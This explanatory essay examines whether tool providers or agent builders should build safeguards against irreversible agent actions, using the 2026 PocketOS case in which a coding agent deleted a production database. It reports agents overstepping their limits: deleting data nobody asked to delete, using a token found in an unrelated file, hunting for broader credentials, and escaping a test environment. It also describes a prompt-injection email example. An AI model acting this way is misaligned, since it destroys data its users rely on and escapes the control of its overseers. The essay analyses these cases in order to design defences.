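# Whether Tool Providers or Agent Builders Should Own Safeguards Against Irreversible Agent Actions

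## Agents, irreversible actions and the places a safeguard can stand

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can take actions through tools. A program carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as editing a file, sending an email or changing a database record, whereas a chatbot's output goes to a person who decides what to do with it. The program then feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next step, and the loop continues until the task ends or a person steps in. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent that files receipts from a business trip. It transcribes photographs of the receipts, sorts the expenses and submits them through the employer's software. When that software flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent asks whether it may look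 up the expense policy before it tries again.

Someone can correct a receipt that an agent misfiles, but if the agent deletes a company's only copy of its customer records, perhaps nobody can restore them. A check at some point before the deletion could have stopped it, and the companies involved disagree about which of them should have built that check.

The *harness* is the software around the model. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) defines it as the infrastructure that mediates between the model's output and external action, tracks the work across model calls, and limits what the model may do. The *agent builder* is the company or person that makes the harness and ships the agent. The *tool provider* runs the service the agent acts on, such as a cloud host, a bank or a mail system. The *deployer* is the customer who sets the agent to work and gives it credentials.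 One company can hold more than one role. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude and also builds Claude Code, a programming agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions. Its researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls (single requests by a model to use a tool) from customers' software and had Claude classify them. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, with an email to a customer as the typical case. The researchers saw each call in isolation and could not tell a real trade from a simulated one. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the figure is a poor guide to agents that work in banks.

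### The path of one request

According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a programming agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. It did so by sending the cloud host Railway a request to delete a storage volume, which is a disk that a customer rents and that often holds a database.

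The harness gathers the deployer's instructions, the results of earlier steps and a description of the available tools, and passes them to the model as text. The model returns more text, which may include a tool call with the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The call has not yet changed anything on disk. The company that trained the model influences how readily the model produces such a call, while the agent builder and the deployer control much of what the model reads beforehand.

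Next, the harness separates ordinary replies from tool calls. In the loop Liu describes, the harness applies permission rules at this point, before any call runs. It can run the call, block it, or show an *approval prompt*, a question that a person must answer before the call can run. The agent builder writes this code, and the deployer usually chooses the settings.

The difficulty is that the tool may be very general. Many programming agents can use a command line, which can do nearly anything. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, includes the command that the agent ran. The command runs curl, a standard program for sending web requests, and gives it Railway's address, a token, the word "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. A harmless request to list the customer's volumes would look much the same. To stop deletions,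 an agent builder has to write code that recognises them inside such commands, for every service a customer might use.

The token in that command is an *access token*, a secret string that proves the right to make requests. Its *scope* is the set of requests it permits. Railway's is a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use without further proof of identity. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for bearer tokens, says a server should answer a request that exceeds the token's scope with an error. Scope therefore limits what a token can be used for, but somebody has to set it beforehand.

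The tool provider decides which scopes exist. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and it also lets users grant specific permissions to outside applications. The deployer chooses among these options and decides where to store the token. In the April case, the agent found an account-wide token on the user's machine, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens had not made the right choice obvious.

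The request then reaches the service's application programming interface (API), the set of operations that the service accepts from other programs. Abdelwahab described the contract of Railway's API as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs." (A mutation is an operation that changes data.) The API treated the agent's call like one from a deployment script, and Railway's systems deleted the volume. The tool provider controls this whole last stage. Engineers call a check here *server-side enforcement*, and it applies no matter what software sent the request.

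Finally, the answer returns to the model through the harness. Railway's answer to a deletion request is little more than the word "true", which can mislead. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the user meirelon describes getting that answer, seeing the volume still listed, and sending the deletion repeatedly. The volume was by then waiting out a 48-hour delay before destruction. A model that receives only "true" is no better able than meirelon was to tell a provisional deletion from a final one.

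### What makes an action irreversible

From here on, an *irreversible action* is one that nobody can undo, or that takes far more money or effort to undo than to prevent. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of action. Some leave the world unchanged, like reading a file. Some have an exact inverse, like setting a flag. Some have no inverse but allow acceptable compensation, like cancelling a ticket for a fee. The paper reserves "irreversible" for the fourth kind, which cannot be compensated for with a bearable amount of money or effort, such as deleting unique data "without backup".

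Whether a deletion is irreversible depends partly on whoever runs the storage. Railway, for example, changed the consequence of deleting a volume through its API without changing the call. In mid-April 2026, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the call would permanently delete the volume and all its data. When a customer lost a volume that way on 13 April, a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made in the web dashboard. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), dated 1 May, extended the window to the API. An agent could therefore have sent the same command in mid-April and in mid-May and permanently destroyed data only the first time.

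Railway now uses a *soft delete*, which hides or disables data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period. According to an automated reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway freezes the volume, keeps its data for 48 hours and emails a restoration link to the workspace's administrators. A mistaken deletion can still do harm, because whatever relied on the volume stops working until an administrator uses the link, and an administrator who misses the email loses the data. But on Akamai's cloud, deleting a volume "cannot be undone", according to *Delete a volume*, and requires the general scope for reading and writing volumes.

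Zhai and colleagues conclude that changing the tools can make such acts easier to undo, but a better planner or a more capable model cannot. Their formal proof adds little, since each case follows directly from the definitions of the classes. Their practical remedies are more informative. Services could add operations that compensate for earlier ones, make actions reversible by default, or let workflows put off irreversible steps until late. An agent builder can put off irreversible steps without the tool provider's help.

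Email leaves less time to reverse an action. Gmail offers a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, and after that the sender cannot recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible. Both can be right, because a second message can correct a wrong meeting time but cannot undo the leak of a patient list.

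Finality is part of what customers pay for in some bank transfers. The Federal Reserve describes settlement on its Fedwire Funds Service, through which US banks pay one another, as "immediate, final and irrevocable", and presents this as a benefit to participants. A 48-hour undo on a deleted volume uses some of Railway's storage and inconveniences few people, but the same undo on a settled payment would leave the recipient unsure of keeping the money. A service that handles such payments can still hold an instruction before executing it, but it cannot copy Railway's remedy and reverse the payment afterwards.

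*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) turns these differences into three conditions for exact restoration. First, somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Second, the person or program responsible must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The April deletion failed the second condition for the customer, PocketOS, which could not restore the data itself, although Railway did recover it. A misdirected email fails the third condition, which a backup cannot fix.

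Applying the conditions takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agent applications to tools, and put 115 of the tools, about a fifth, in the class that is hardest to reverse. When Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft labels and 67 were more severe. Some of the differences depended on who might have observed the effect and who could carry out the recovery, which are facts about a particular deployment that cannot be learned from a tool's name.

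### Where a check can stand

A check could go at any of four places on the request's path, or at a fifth after the damage is done. These places differ most in the information available at each.

| Place | Who controls it | Information available | Information or power missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that trained it | The task, the conversation, the results of earlier steps | The service's present state; often, whether a deletion there is final |
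| Harness | The agent builder, through code; the deployer, through settings | All that the model has read, the exact call, the deployer's rules, and a person's answer if it asks | What the service will do with the call; the meaning of commands it cannot interpret |
| Credential | The tool provider, who defines scopes; the deployer, who picks one | Only the limits fixed when somebody created the token | The purpose of this particular request |
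| Service | The tool provider | The token, the operation, the target, and the service's own records of environments and backups | The task and the deployer's instructions; often, whether a person or a program is calling |
| Recovery | Whoever kept a copy | The actual effect | Anything nobody saved; any power over outsiders who have already seen or acted |

Agent builders are partly responsible for recovery, since a harness can save copies too. In *L3M* (2026), the harness stores a file's old contents before each write so that it can reverse the agent's edits. This works for files the harness can reach. For effects elsewhere, the harness can restore the agent's own state, but it "cannot recall what the world already saw". It can't undo web requests or the sending of code to a remote server, so the design relies on tokens that name the permitted destinations.

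### Four answers, and a party the question leaves out

Each answer to "whose job is it?" favours a different row of the table:

- The tool provider should make its service safe against destructive requests whoever sends them; Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writing for the database-tool maker Prisma, calls such disasters "tool failures" rather than agent failures.
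- The agent builder should stop the action in the harness, and OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* accordingly advises builders to keep approval prompts on for every operation, reads included.
- The company that trains the model should teach it to hold back, as Anthropic tries to do by rewarding Claude in training when it pauses over an ambiguous instruction.
- The parties should divide the duty explicitly, as cloud hosts and their customers already divide responsibility for security.

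The disagreement over who should own the safeguard comes down to five points. First, the reason for a request is known on the agent's side, and its consequences are known on the service's side. Second, a single change at Railway protects its customers from every agent, while a single change in a harness protects that agent's users on every service whose commands it can interpret. Third, the loss falls first on the deployer and the deployer's customers, which affects who has a reason to pay for a safeguard. Fourth, a service may be unable to tell an agent from a person, because a bearer token doesn't prove who is holding it. Fifth, some services will never add a waiting period, so the check for those has to go somewhere else.

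The choice between tool providers and agent builders leaves out the deployer, who writes the task, provides the token, picks the approval settings and decides whether to keep separate backups. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but Anthropic found that newer users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of active monitoring. That interpretation is reasonable for most programming work, but an interruption comes too late to stop a deletion that completes in a single call.

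Still, the deployer chooses from options that other people designed. A small company cannot add a soft delete to its cloud host or rewrite its agent's harness. Abdelwahab notes that many of Railway's customers now arrive through an agent, and that their experience varies much more than that of the engineers the platform was first built for. Some of these customers will not know what an account-wide token permits until an agent has used one.

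## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. He did not know what his Railway token permitted until an agent had used it. The fullest account of the deletion is his X post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway's account confirms the command, what the token permitted, and that the deletion was immediate. The evidence for what happened inside Cursor is Crane's word and the text he quotes from the agent.

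### What the agent did

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was working on a routine task in staging, the test copy of PocketOS's system that customers do not use. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this, it used a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains from the command line. The agent sent the volumeDelete request with this token, deleting the volume that held PocketOS's live production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

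Crane's post dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. He wrote on Saturday about "yesterday afternoon" and mentioned that Railway had promoted its interface for agents on 23 April, the day before the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also give the 24th. Some reports imply the 25th instead. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls the Sunday "the day after the initial incident", and Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, places the recovery on Monday, two days after the deletion. Both probably took the date of Crane's post for the date of the deletion.

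On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, the newest it could recover at that point. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories from Stripe, a payment processor. The restored database was missing his newest customers, though Stripe was still billing them.

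### Why nothing stopped it

PocketOS had written safety rules into its project configuration, and Cursor supplies a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's request. The agent's later reply quotes two rules, one telling it, with an expletive, never to guess, and the other telling it never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asks for them. Gizmodo's *Claude-powered agent apparently deletes company database, debases itself further in confession* also treats both lines as instructions the agent had received. Git records versions of code, and the deletion was a web request to Railway, so the second rule did not literally cover it, though the rule's purpose clearly did. A better-worded rule might have helped, but the harness would still have had nothing in place to enforce it. Crane correctly calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

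Those quoted rules come from what Crane calls the agent's confession, its reply when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent listed the rules and wrote that it had guessed a staging deletion would affect only staging, and that it had never checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, though Crane treats it as testimony. A language model asked about its earlier conduct produces text that fits the conversation so far, which by then included the command, its result and Crane's question. The claim about guessing may be accurate or only a plausible story that fits the outcome. Live Science raises the same doubt and adds that agents can be sycophantic towards the user. A log of the model's output just before the deletion call would be much better evidence.

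Crane says the wording of the rules in the reply is consistent with Cursor's documented prompt and with his own project rules, so the model probably had those rules in its input when it sent the request.

Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop commands that might alter or destroy production environments. He also cites its advice that a person should approve privileged operations, and its Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. But he does not say whether Plan Mode was on or whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands, which makes it harder to assign responsibility. If Cursor was set to ask and ran the command anyway, the agent builder's safeguard failed, but if PocketOS had switched the prompts off, it had given up that safeguard itself as the deployer.

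Crane points instead to earlier failures. He writes that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, after an agent kept running commands even though the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". That is a reason to distrust the control in general, but it doesn't show that the control failed at PocketOS.

Cursor could also have kept the token out of the agent's reach. O'Reilly's *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database* suggests running agents in a sandbox, where they can see only some of the computer's files, though it says this makes them less useful. The essay also recommends tokens that expire. If PocketOS had generated each token when it needed one, the agent would have had to ask a person for it, and that person might have asked what it was for.

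### What the token could do

Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token gives full control. O'Reilly repeats a version of this claim. Abdelwahab lists account, workspace and project tokens, plus OAuth for outside applications. He recommends the workspace token for a team's automated builds and deployments, and notes that users can limit a project token to one environment, such as staging.

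So Crane was wrong about environments, because a project token limited to staging should have failed against a production volume. But he had made the token to manage domains for PocketOS's services, not for work in staging, and if those services included live ones, the token needed access to production. Account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, but on Abdelwahab's description none of them limits what the holder can do there. Even the narrowest token that suited Crane's purpose could therefore probably have deleted the production volume. Abdelwahab says that "the right scope existed", which is true for the staging work, but Crane's complaint still holds for a token that could only change domains.

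A narrower token for the agent alone would not have been enough either. The O'Reilly essay notes that an agent with limited credentials may search for broader ones, and reports that this had recently happened to one of the author's clients.

### The missing delay and the backups

Railway's web dashboard asked users to confirm a deletion and then allowed 48 hours for recovery, but its API did neither. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told Leib that the agent had called "a legacy endpoint" (an older address for requests) that lacked the company's delayed-delete logic. The word "legacy" makes the gap sound more obscure than it was. Abdelwahab describes the API as the one that customers' deployment scripts relied on, and another customer had lost a volume through it on 13 April, according to the support thread *Postgress volume lost*.

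Railway had other protections that didn't apply. Its Guardrails feature lets a workspace's administrators disable certain actions for other members, but the two policies then available restricted public web addresses and network proxies, neither of which concerned deletion. Railway also lets users collect changes to a project and review them before any takes effect, but the agent's direct request skipped that step.

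Crane thinks the API should have required a confirmation that an agent could not complete alone, such as a code sent by text message. The O'Reilly essay objects that cloud APIs exist for automation, and that a customer who wants a person to confirm each deletion has to build that step. This is a fair objection to a confirmation, because nobody is there to give one when a script runs at night. It is a much weaker objection to a delay, because the script can still send its deletion and carry on, and the owner gets two days to notice a mistake.

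The last safeguard was the backups. Crane found that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and he quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes them all. He calls this a snapshot rather than a backup, since it offers no protection if the volume is deleted. Abdelwahab says customers can schedule their own backups, and Railway separately keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. He says the API call also deleted the backups' records, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard, so Crane could not distinguish them from deleted backups.

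### Who blamed whom

Crane accused Cursor of marketing safety it did not deliver. He considered Railway's failures "arguably worse" because they were built into its design and affected every customer with live data on the platform. He left the question of the model's responsibility, and therefore Anthropic's, for a separate post. He summarized the incident as a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup design failure, all affecting one company on one afternoon.

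Many readers noticed that PocketOS is missing from that list. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in the headline of *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") that the internet had sided against Crane. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, some critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, and Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." He did admit to part of the error. He had stored the token without knowing what it gave access to, and he wrote that he would never have done so had he known. He told Leib, "I thought we were protected."

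Cooper, by contrast, described the agent as a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions. Both men are describing the same fact, that nobody deliberately gave the agent the token but it had been left in a file the agent could read. "Granted" implies that the mistake was the customer's, while "found" leaves open whether a token for managing domains should have been able to delete a database.

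Railway's position was not quite consistent. Abdelwahab said that the API had honoured an authenticated request, which amounts to defending it as working as designed. But according to Crane, Cooper first replied on X that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Railway changed the API within days, so in practice it acted on Cooper's first reaction.

The O'Reilly essay blames ordinary faults that predate AI, namely a token that had too much power, was stored on disk and never expired. It argues that AI amplifies such faults because a person would have made the same mistakes more slowly and might have noticed partway. That seems right about the search for a token, when a person would have had time to wonder whether to use it. But it doesn't apply to the deletion itself, because an engineer who sent the same request by mistake would have lost the volume just as quickly.

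Cursor and Anthropic are largely absent from the exchange. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from either about its part in the deletion. Leib asked both for comment and Live Science asked Anthropic, and neither report includes an answer. Cursor's maker is best placed to explain whether an approval prompt should have appeared, so the lack of a response from it is the largest gap in the account.

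### The recovery and the change to the API

Railway recovered the data, as Crane announced on X. Tom's Hardware dates the announcement to Monday 27 April and Leib to the Sunday, a difference that time zones may explain. Cooper told Leib that his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after he and Crane connected. The outage had by then lasted more than 30 hours, so most of the delay came before the restoration work began. Neither Cooper nor Abdelwahab specifies which copy supplied the data, but Railway's emphasis on its offsite disaster backups suggests that the data came from those.

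The loss therefore proved reversible, but PocketOS could not have counted on that. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. The offsite copies existed to protect against failures of Railway's own equipment, and Crane knew of no published promise that customers could use them after a mistake. According to the O'Reilly essay, a customer who made the same call with a valid credential at Amazon, Microsoft or Google would have lost the data permanently without a separate backup. The restoration also did not undo the disruption to the rental firms on Saturday.

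By Tuesday 28 April, when Abdelwahab's post appeared, Railway had extended the 48-hour window to the API and delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers create tokens, so that the scope of each token type would be obvious.

These changes meet only some of Crane's demands. He asked for a confirmation step outside the agent's control. Railway instead gave customers time to undo a deletion, which would have helped PocketOS at least as much. He asked for tokens limited to specific operations, but Railway promised only a clearer choice among the existing types. He also asked cloud hosts to publish how quickly they would recover a customer's data after a destructive event, but Abdelwahab's post gives no recovery time.

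## The case for making the service responsible

Railway closed the gap behind the PocketOS deletion by changing its own API, so Cursor and other agents did not need to change. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), the change is meant to stop "a runaway script or an overeager agent" from wiping out data with a single request. The same 48 hours protect a customer who types the wrong volume's identifier by hand. People who think tool providers should own the safeguard want other services to do the same. Their main argument comes from web security, where engineers had to decide, long before AI agents existed, whether a service could rely on other people's software to do its checks.

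### Never trust the client

A *client* is a program that sends requests, and a *server* is a program that answers them. When someone fills in a web form, the browser is the client. It often checks the entries and shows an error if, say, an email address has no @ sign. The website's server then repeats the check. MDN's *Input validation*, part of a reference work for web developers, recommends the browser's check because it gives the user immediate feedback, but requires the server's check because an attacker may "subvert or completely bypass the front-end code".

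Bypassing a web form's checks takes little skill. The form runs on the visitor's computer, so the visitor can alter it, or ignore it and send the request with another program. According to the tutorial *Never trust submitted input*, the server can't tell whether a request was sent from the site's own page, or even from a browser. A visitor who uses curl, as PocketOS's agent did, can leave out required fields, change hidden values and skip the browser's checks. Engineers summarize this as "never trust the client". Some governments require server-side validation, including Queensland's, which lists it as mandatory in *Module 4*, part of a standard for web forms.

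The non-profit MITRE lists the mistake in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of kinds of software flaw. *CWE-602*, "Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security", covers any product whose server depends on the client to run a mechanism meant to protect the server. In MITRE's example, a server accepts two commands. AUTH checks a user's name and password, and CHANGE-ADDRESS updates the address on file for a named user. The official client always sends AUTH first and stops if it fails, so the server's programmers assumed that anyone sending CHANGE-ADDRESS had already passed that check. An attacker deletes the AUTH step from the client and sends CHANGE-ADDRESS with somebody else's name, and the server makes the change.

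MITRE recommends duplicating every client-side check on the server. The client-side checks still have some use, since they show honest users their errors sooner, and a server that receives input the official client would have rejected may be under attack.

The mistake remains common. In July 2026, GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 285 vulnerabilities that referred to CWE-602. In one case GCVE records, a WordPress plugin for prize games accepted whichever prize the player's browser submitted, so a player could take the most valuable prize every time by changing one number.

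The general principle appears in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sets out eight design principles for shared computers. One of them, *complete mediation*, is that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They concluded that designers need a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed. A check that exists only in the client breaks the principle, because any request that bypasses the client goes unchecked.

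### A harness is a client

An agent's harness, like a browser, runs on someone else's computer, its owner can change its settings, and the service receives only the request. The blog post *AI Agents Security* applies the same reasoning even to an agent that a company builds for its own website. It compares the agent to a defence lawyer visiting a prison, where the staff cooperate with the lawyer but don't assume that the lawyer is on their side. On this view, the agent should have only the rights of the customer it works for and should act only through an API that applies the ordinary business rules. If a customer under 18 tries to buy alcohol, the post argues that the check in the shopping cart should stop the sale, not the model.

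OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, takes the same position and cites complete mediation. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises companies to put authorisation in the systems the agent calls "rather than relying on an LLM to decide if an action is allowed". Excessive agency ranked sixth in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* puts it third in the 2026 list. Google gives app developers similar advice in Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, which says services behind an agent should "double-check every request".

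The argument is stronger because many harnesses can connect to the same service. Abdelwahab names Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and GitHub Copilot among the applications that can connect to Railway, and any customer can write another. Railway can't see whether a harness has approval prompts switched on or what instructions the model received. Even if all four of those harnesses checked for Railway's deletion command, a customer's own script could still send it without a check.

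Changing the model doesn't help much either, according to *Agent Security Hardening*, a practitioner's guide from solomonneas.dev. An agent running Haiku, Anthropic's small model, found and used a deletion operation in the practitioner's own API, and the data had to be restored from a snapshot. The guide reports the same pattern with larger models from other companies and concludes that "model size and vendor are not a defense". This is one person's experience, and the guide's further claim that any model with tool access will eventually try every operation goes well beyond it.

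Google's cloud databases illustrate the difference between the two locations because Google offers the same safeguard in both. Many companies manage their databases with Terraform, a program that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. According to OpenFabr's copy of the documentation for Google's Terraform add-on, a setting called deletionProtection makes Terraform refuse to delete a database, but it works only within Terraform. To block deletion through the API, the command line and the web console as well, the customer has to turn on a different setting, which Google's servers enforce. Either setting would stop an agent that tried to delete the database with Terraform, but only the server's setting would stop one that sent the deletion by curl.

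Some services acknowledge that they can't enforce anything through the agent's software. MainWP makes a dashboard for managing many WordPress sites and offers a server program that lets agents use it. When an agent connects, the program instructs the model to present a plan and get the user's approval before changing a site. MainWP's documentation says that each client decides what to do with those instructions, "so they guide the AI without enforcing anything." The program itself enforces confirmation by refusing any destructive request that lacks a valid confirmation token. *Security best practices to build with AI*, from the online-shop software maker commercetools, applies the older form of the maxim to code that agents write. It calls hiding a button from shoppers "a courtesy, not a boundary" and says the server must check sensitive actions such as price changes.

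### Authorised requests that nobody wanted

The analogy has a serious weakness. In MITRE's example, the attacker has no right to change the address, so an authorization check on the server would stop the attack. Railway's server did check authorization in April, but it allowed the request because the token was valid and its scope included deletion. PocketOS lost its database even though Railway had done what complete mediation requires.

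SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) calls this kind of action "authorized but not appropriate". In its example, an agent has a valid identity, approved access to customer records and permission to send email, but it sends sensitive records to the wrong person. A security system can verify the identity and permissions, but the customer still has to decide whether the result was acceptable.

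Saltzer and Schroeder drew a similar line. Their definition of protection excludes features "usable only for mistake prevention", and they thought it wrong to call a system secure if it had only such features. But two of their other principles address honest mistakes. *Least privilege* gives each program only the rights its job requires, which they say is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error. *Separation of privilege* requires two keys, held separately, so that no single accident is enough to compromise what they protect. Both principles restrict how much authority a program has, and checking that authority on every request doesn't help if it is too broad.

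In the comments on *AI Agents Security*, a reader called Henry objects that an agent can do damage that its user could do but never would, such as raising an automatic monthly contribution tenfold. The author replies that risks to the user and risks to the system need different treatment. If a caller tricks a grandmother into paying a false bail demand with gift cards, the problem is hers and not her bank's, but the bank would have a problem if the same trick worked on its teller.

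By that reasoning, the PocketOS deletion was a risk to the user, because the agent used its owner's rights and Railway's other customers were unaffected. Taken alone, the maxim therefore supports Railway's first defence, that its API had honoured an authenticated request, at least as well as it supports Crane's complaint.

Making the service responsible also requires the premise that a service should protect customers from requests they had every right to make but did not intend. Railway had already accepted this for people, since its dashboard gave them 48 hours to change their minds. In a thread about PocketOS on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, the commenter dabinat defended the premise while blaming Crane much more than Railway. Dabinat wrote that users delete things by accident however many times the software asks whether they are sure, and that keeping the data for a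 few more hours costs very little. This leaves a narrower but still strong version of the maxim, which is that if a service offers protection against mistakes, that protection shouldn't depend on which client sent the request.

Some agents behave like attackers, and for them the original maxim applies unchanged. SiliconANGLE describes how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 while trying to pass a test. They broke out of their environment, exploited vulnerabilities and stole credentials over more than 17,000 actions. But a service that checks only authority can't stop an agent that presents a stolen credential while it is still valid.

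### What a service can enforce

A service can limit what a credential permits, make particular objects harder to delete, or change what happens after it accepts a request.

Narrow scopes are the most direct way to apply least privilege. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises incoming email. A malicious message contains hidden instructions to search the inbox and forward what it finds. If the assistant's token allows only reading, the mail service will reject any attempt to send mail, however the model responds. commercetools likewise tells customers to keep its agent tools read-only for exploratory work and allow changes only when a task needs them.

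Scopes don't prevent mistakes within the permitted range. An agent that removes old test databases needs permission to delete databases, and it can delete the wrong one. Services also make scopes broader than customers need. Akamai, for example, puts deletion in the same scope as every other change to a volume. The Haiku agent's owner went further than any scope and removed the deletion operation from the server, which works only if nobody needs to delete anything through the API.

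Another safeguard is deletion protection, a setting on the resource itself. According to Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance*, any attempt to delete a database fails while the setting is on. The customer must first switch it off, which separates deliberate deletions from incidental ones, such as when a program replaces a database as a side effect of another change. Google Cloud's *Deletion behaviors*, guidance for developers of the Terraform add-on, recommends having the protection on by default for resources that cannot be recovered once deleted.

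Defaults matter because customers who don't know about a setting won't turn it on. Google Cloud enables deletion protection by default when someone creates a database in the web console or through Terraform, and leaves it off otherwise. A script or agent that creates a database through the command line therefore gets no protection unless it turns the setting on. The setting also doesn't protect a database when someone deletes the whole project that contains it. And if one token can both switch off the protection and delete the database, an agent with that token can delete a protected database in two requests.

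Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *fail-safe defaults*, under which a system refuses access unless someone has explicitly allowed it, suggests a better arrangement. MainWP's program applies the principle to operations: it treats an operation as destructive and requires confirmation unless the operation's makers have declared it harmless.

Staged changes, such as Railway's, and previews deal with an agent that has misunderstood what its request will do. MainWP's program, for example, responds to a deletion request by listing what the deletion would affect and returning a one-time token. The deletion runs only if the client sends that token back within five minutes, for the same operation with the same arguments, so an agent can't get approval to remove one plugin and then use that approval to remove a site.

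A preview depends on the judgment of whoever reads it, though, and it protects only requests that go through it. The PocketOS deletion did not go through one. MainWP's program sits in front of the dashboard, so an agent that found the underlying password could perhaps contact the dashboard directly. MainWP has moved part of the check into the dashboard itself, which from version 6.3 rejects an update request that contains neither a confirmation nor a request for a preview.

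Soft delete is the strongest of these measures against an authorised mistake because it needs no judgement at the moment of the request. *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, from the computer vision company Roboflow, describes a 30-day trash that covers deletions from the dashboard, the API, the programming library and the command line. This gives an owner far longer to notice a mistake than Railway's 48-hour window, which could expire over a weekend.

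A soft delete does not prevent immediate damage. Roboflow cancels any training job running on a deleted project, so even a mistake reversed within minutes can interrupt work. Roboflow also lets customers empty the trash at once. If an agent's credentials allow that too, the 30 days do not protect against an agent that empties the trash to free storage space. Some customers want their data gone immediately, and one Hacker News commenter complained that companies had only hidden his data after he asked them to erase it under European privacy law.

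Deletion limits cap how many objects a client can remove in a given period. OWASP lists rate limits among the measures that "will not prevent Excessive Agency" but can reduce the damage, since they leave more time for someone to notice. Suppose an agent starts deleting 10,000 customer records one at a time, and the service allows 100 an hour. An owner who checks after three hours will have lost 300. The same limit would not have helped PocketOS, which lost everything in one request. Bulk operations can also delete many objects in one request, so a limit has to count the objects affected, not the requests.

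### Confirmations that an agent can answer

Crane's first complaint about Railway was that its API didn't ask for confirmation. On Hacker News, the commenter whartung replied that if the API had returned "Are you sure (Y/N)?", the agent "would have just said 'Yes' anyway." Whartung added that if Railway had required one request to prepare the deletion and another to carry it out, the agent would have looked up the procedure and followed it. The commenter andy81 wrote more generally that agents "automate away intentional friction" such as confirmation prompts. Both concluded that permissions were the remedy.

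The objection holds for any confirmation that the agent can supply by itself. MainWP warns in its documentation that a flawed client could read "hmm, maybe" as a yes, or claim that the user had confirmed when the user had not. MainWP's token proves that the client asked for a preview, but not that a person saw one. MainWP also lets customers turn confirmation off for unattended work, and the calling program then has to mark its own requests as confirmed.

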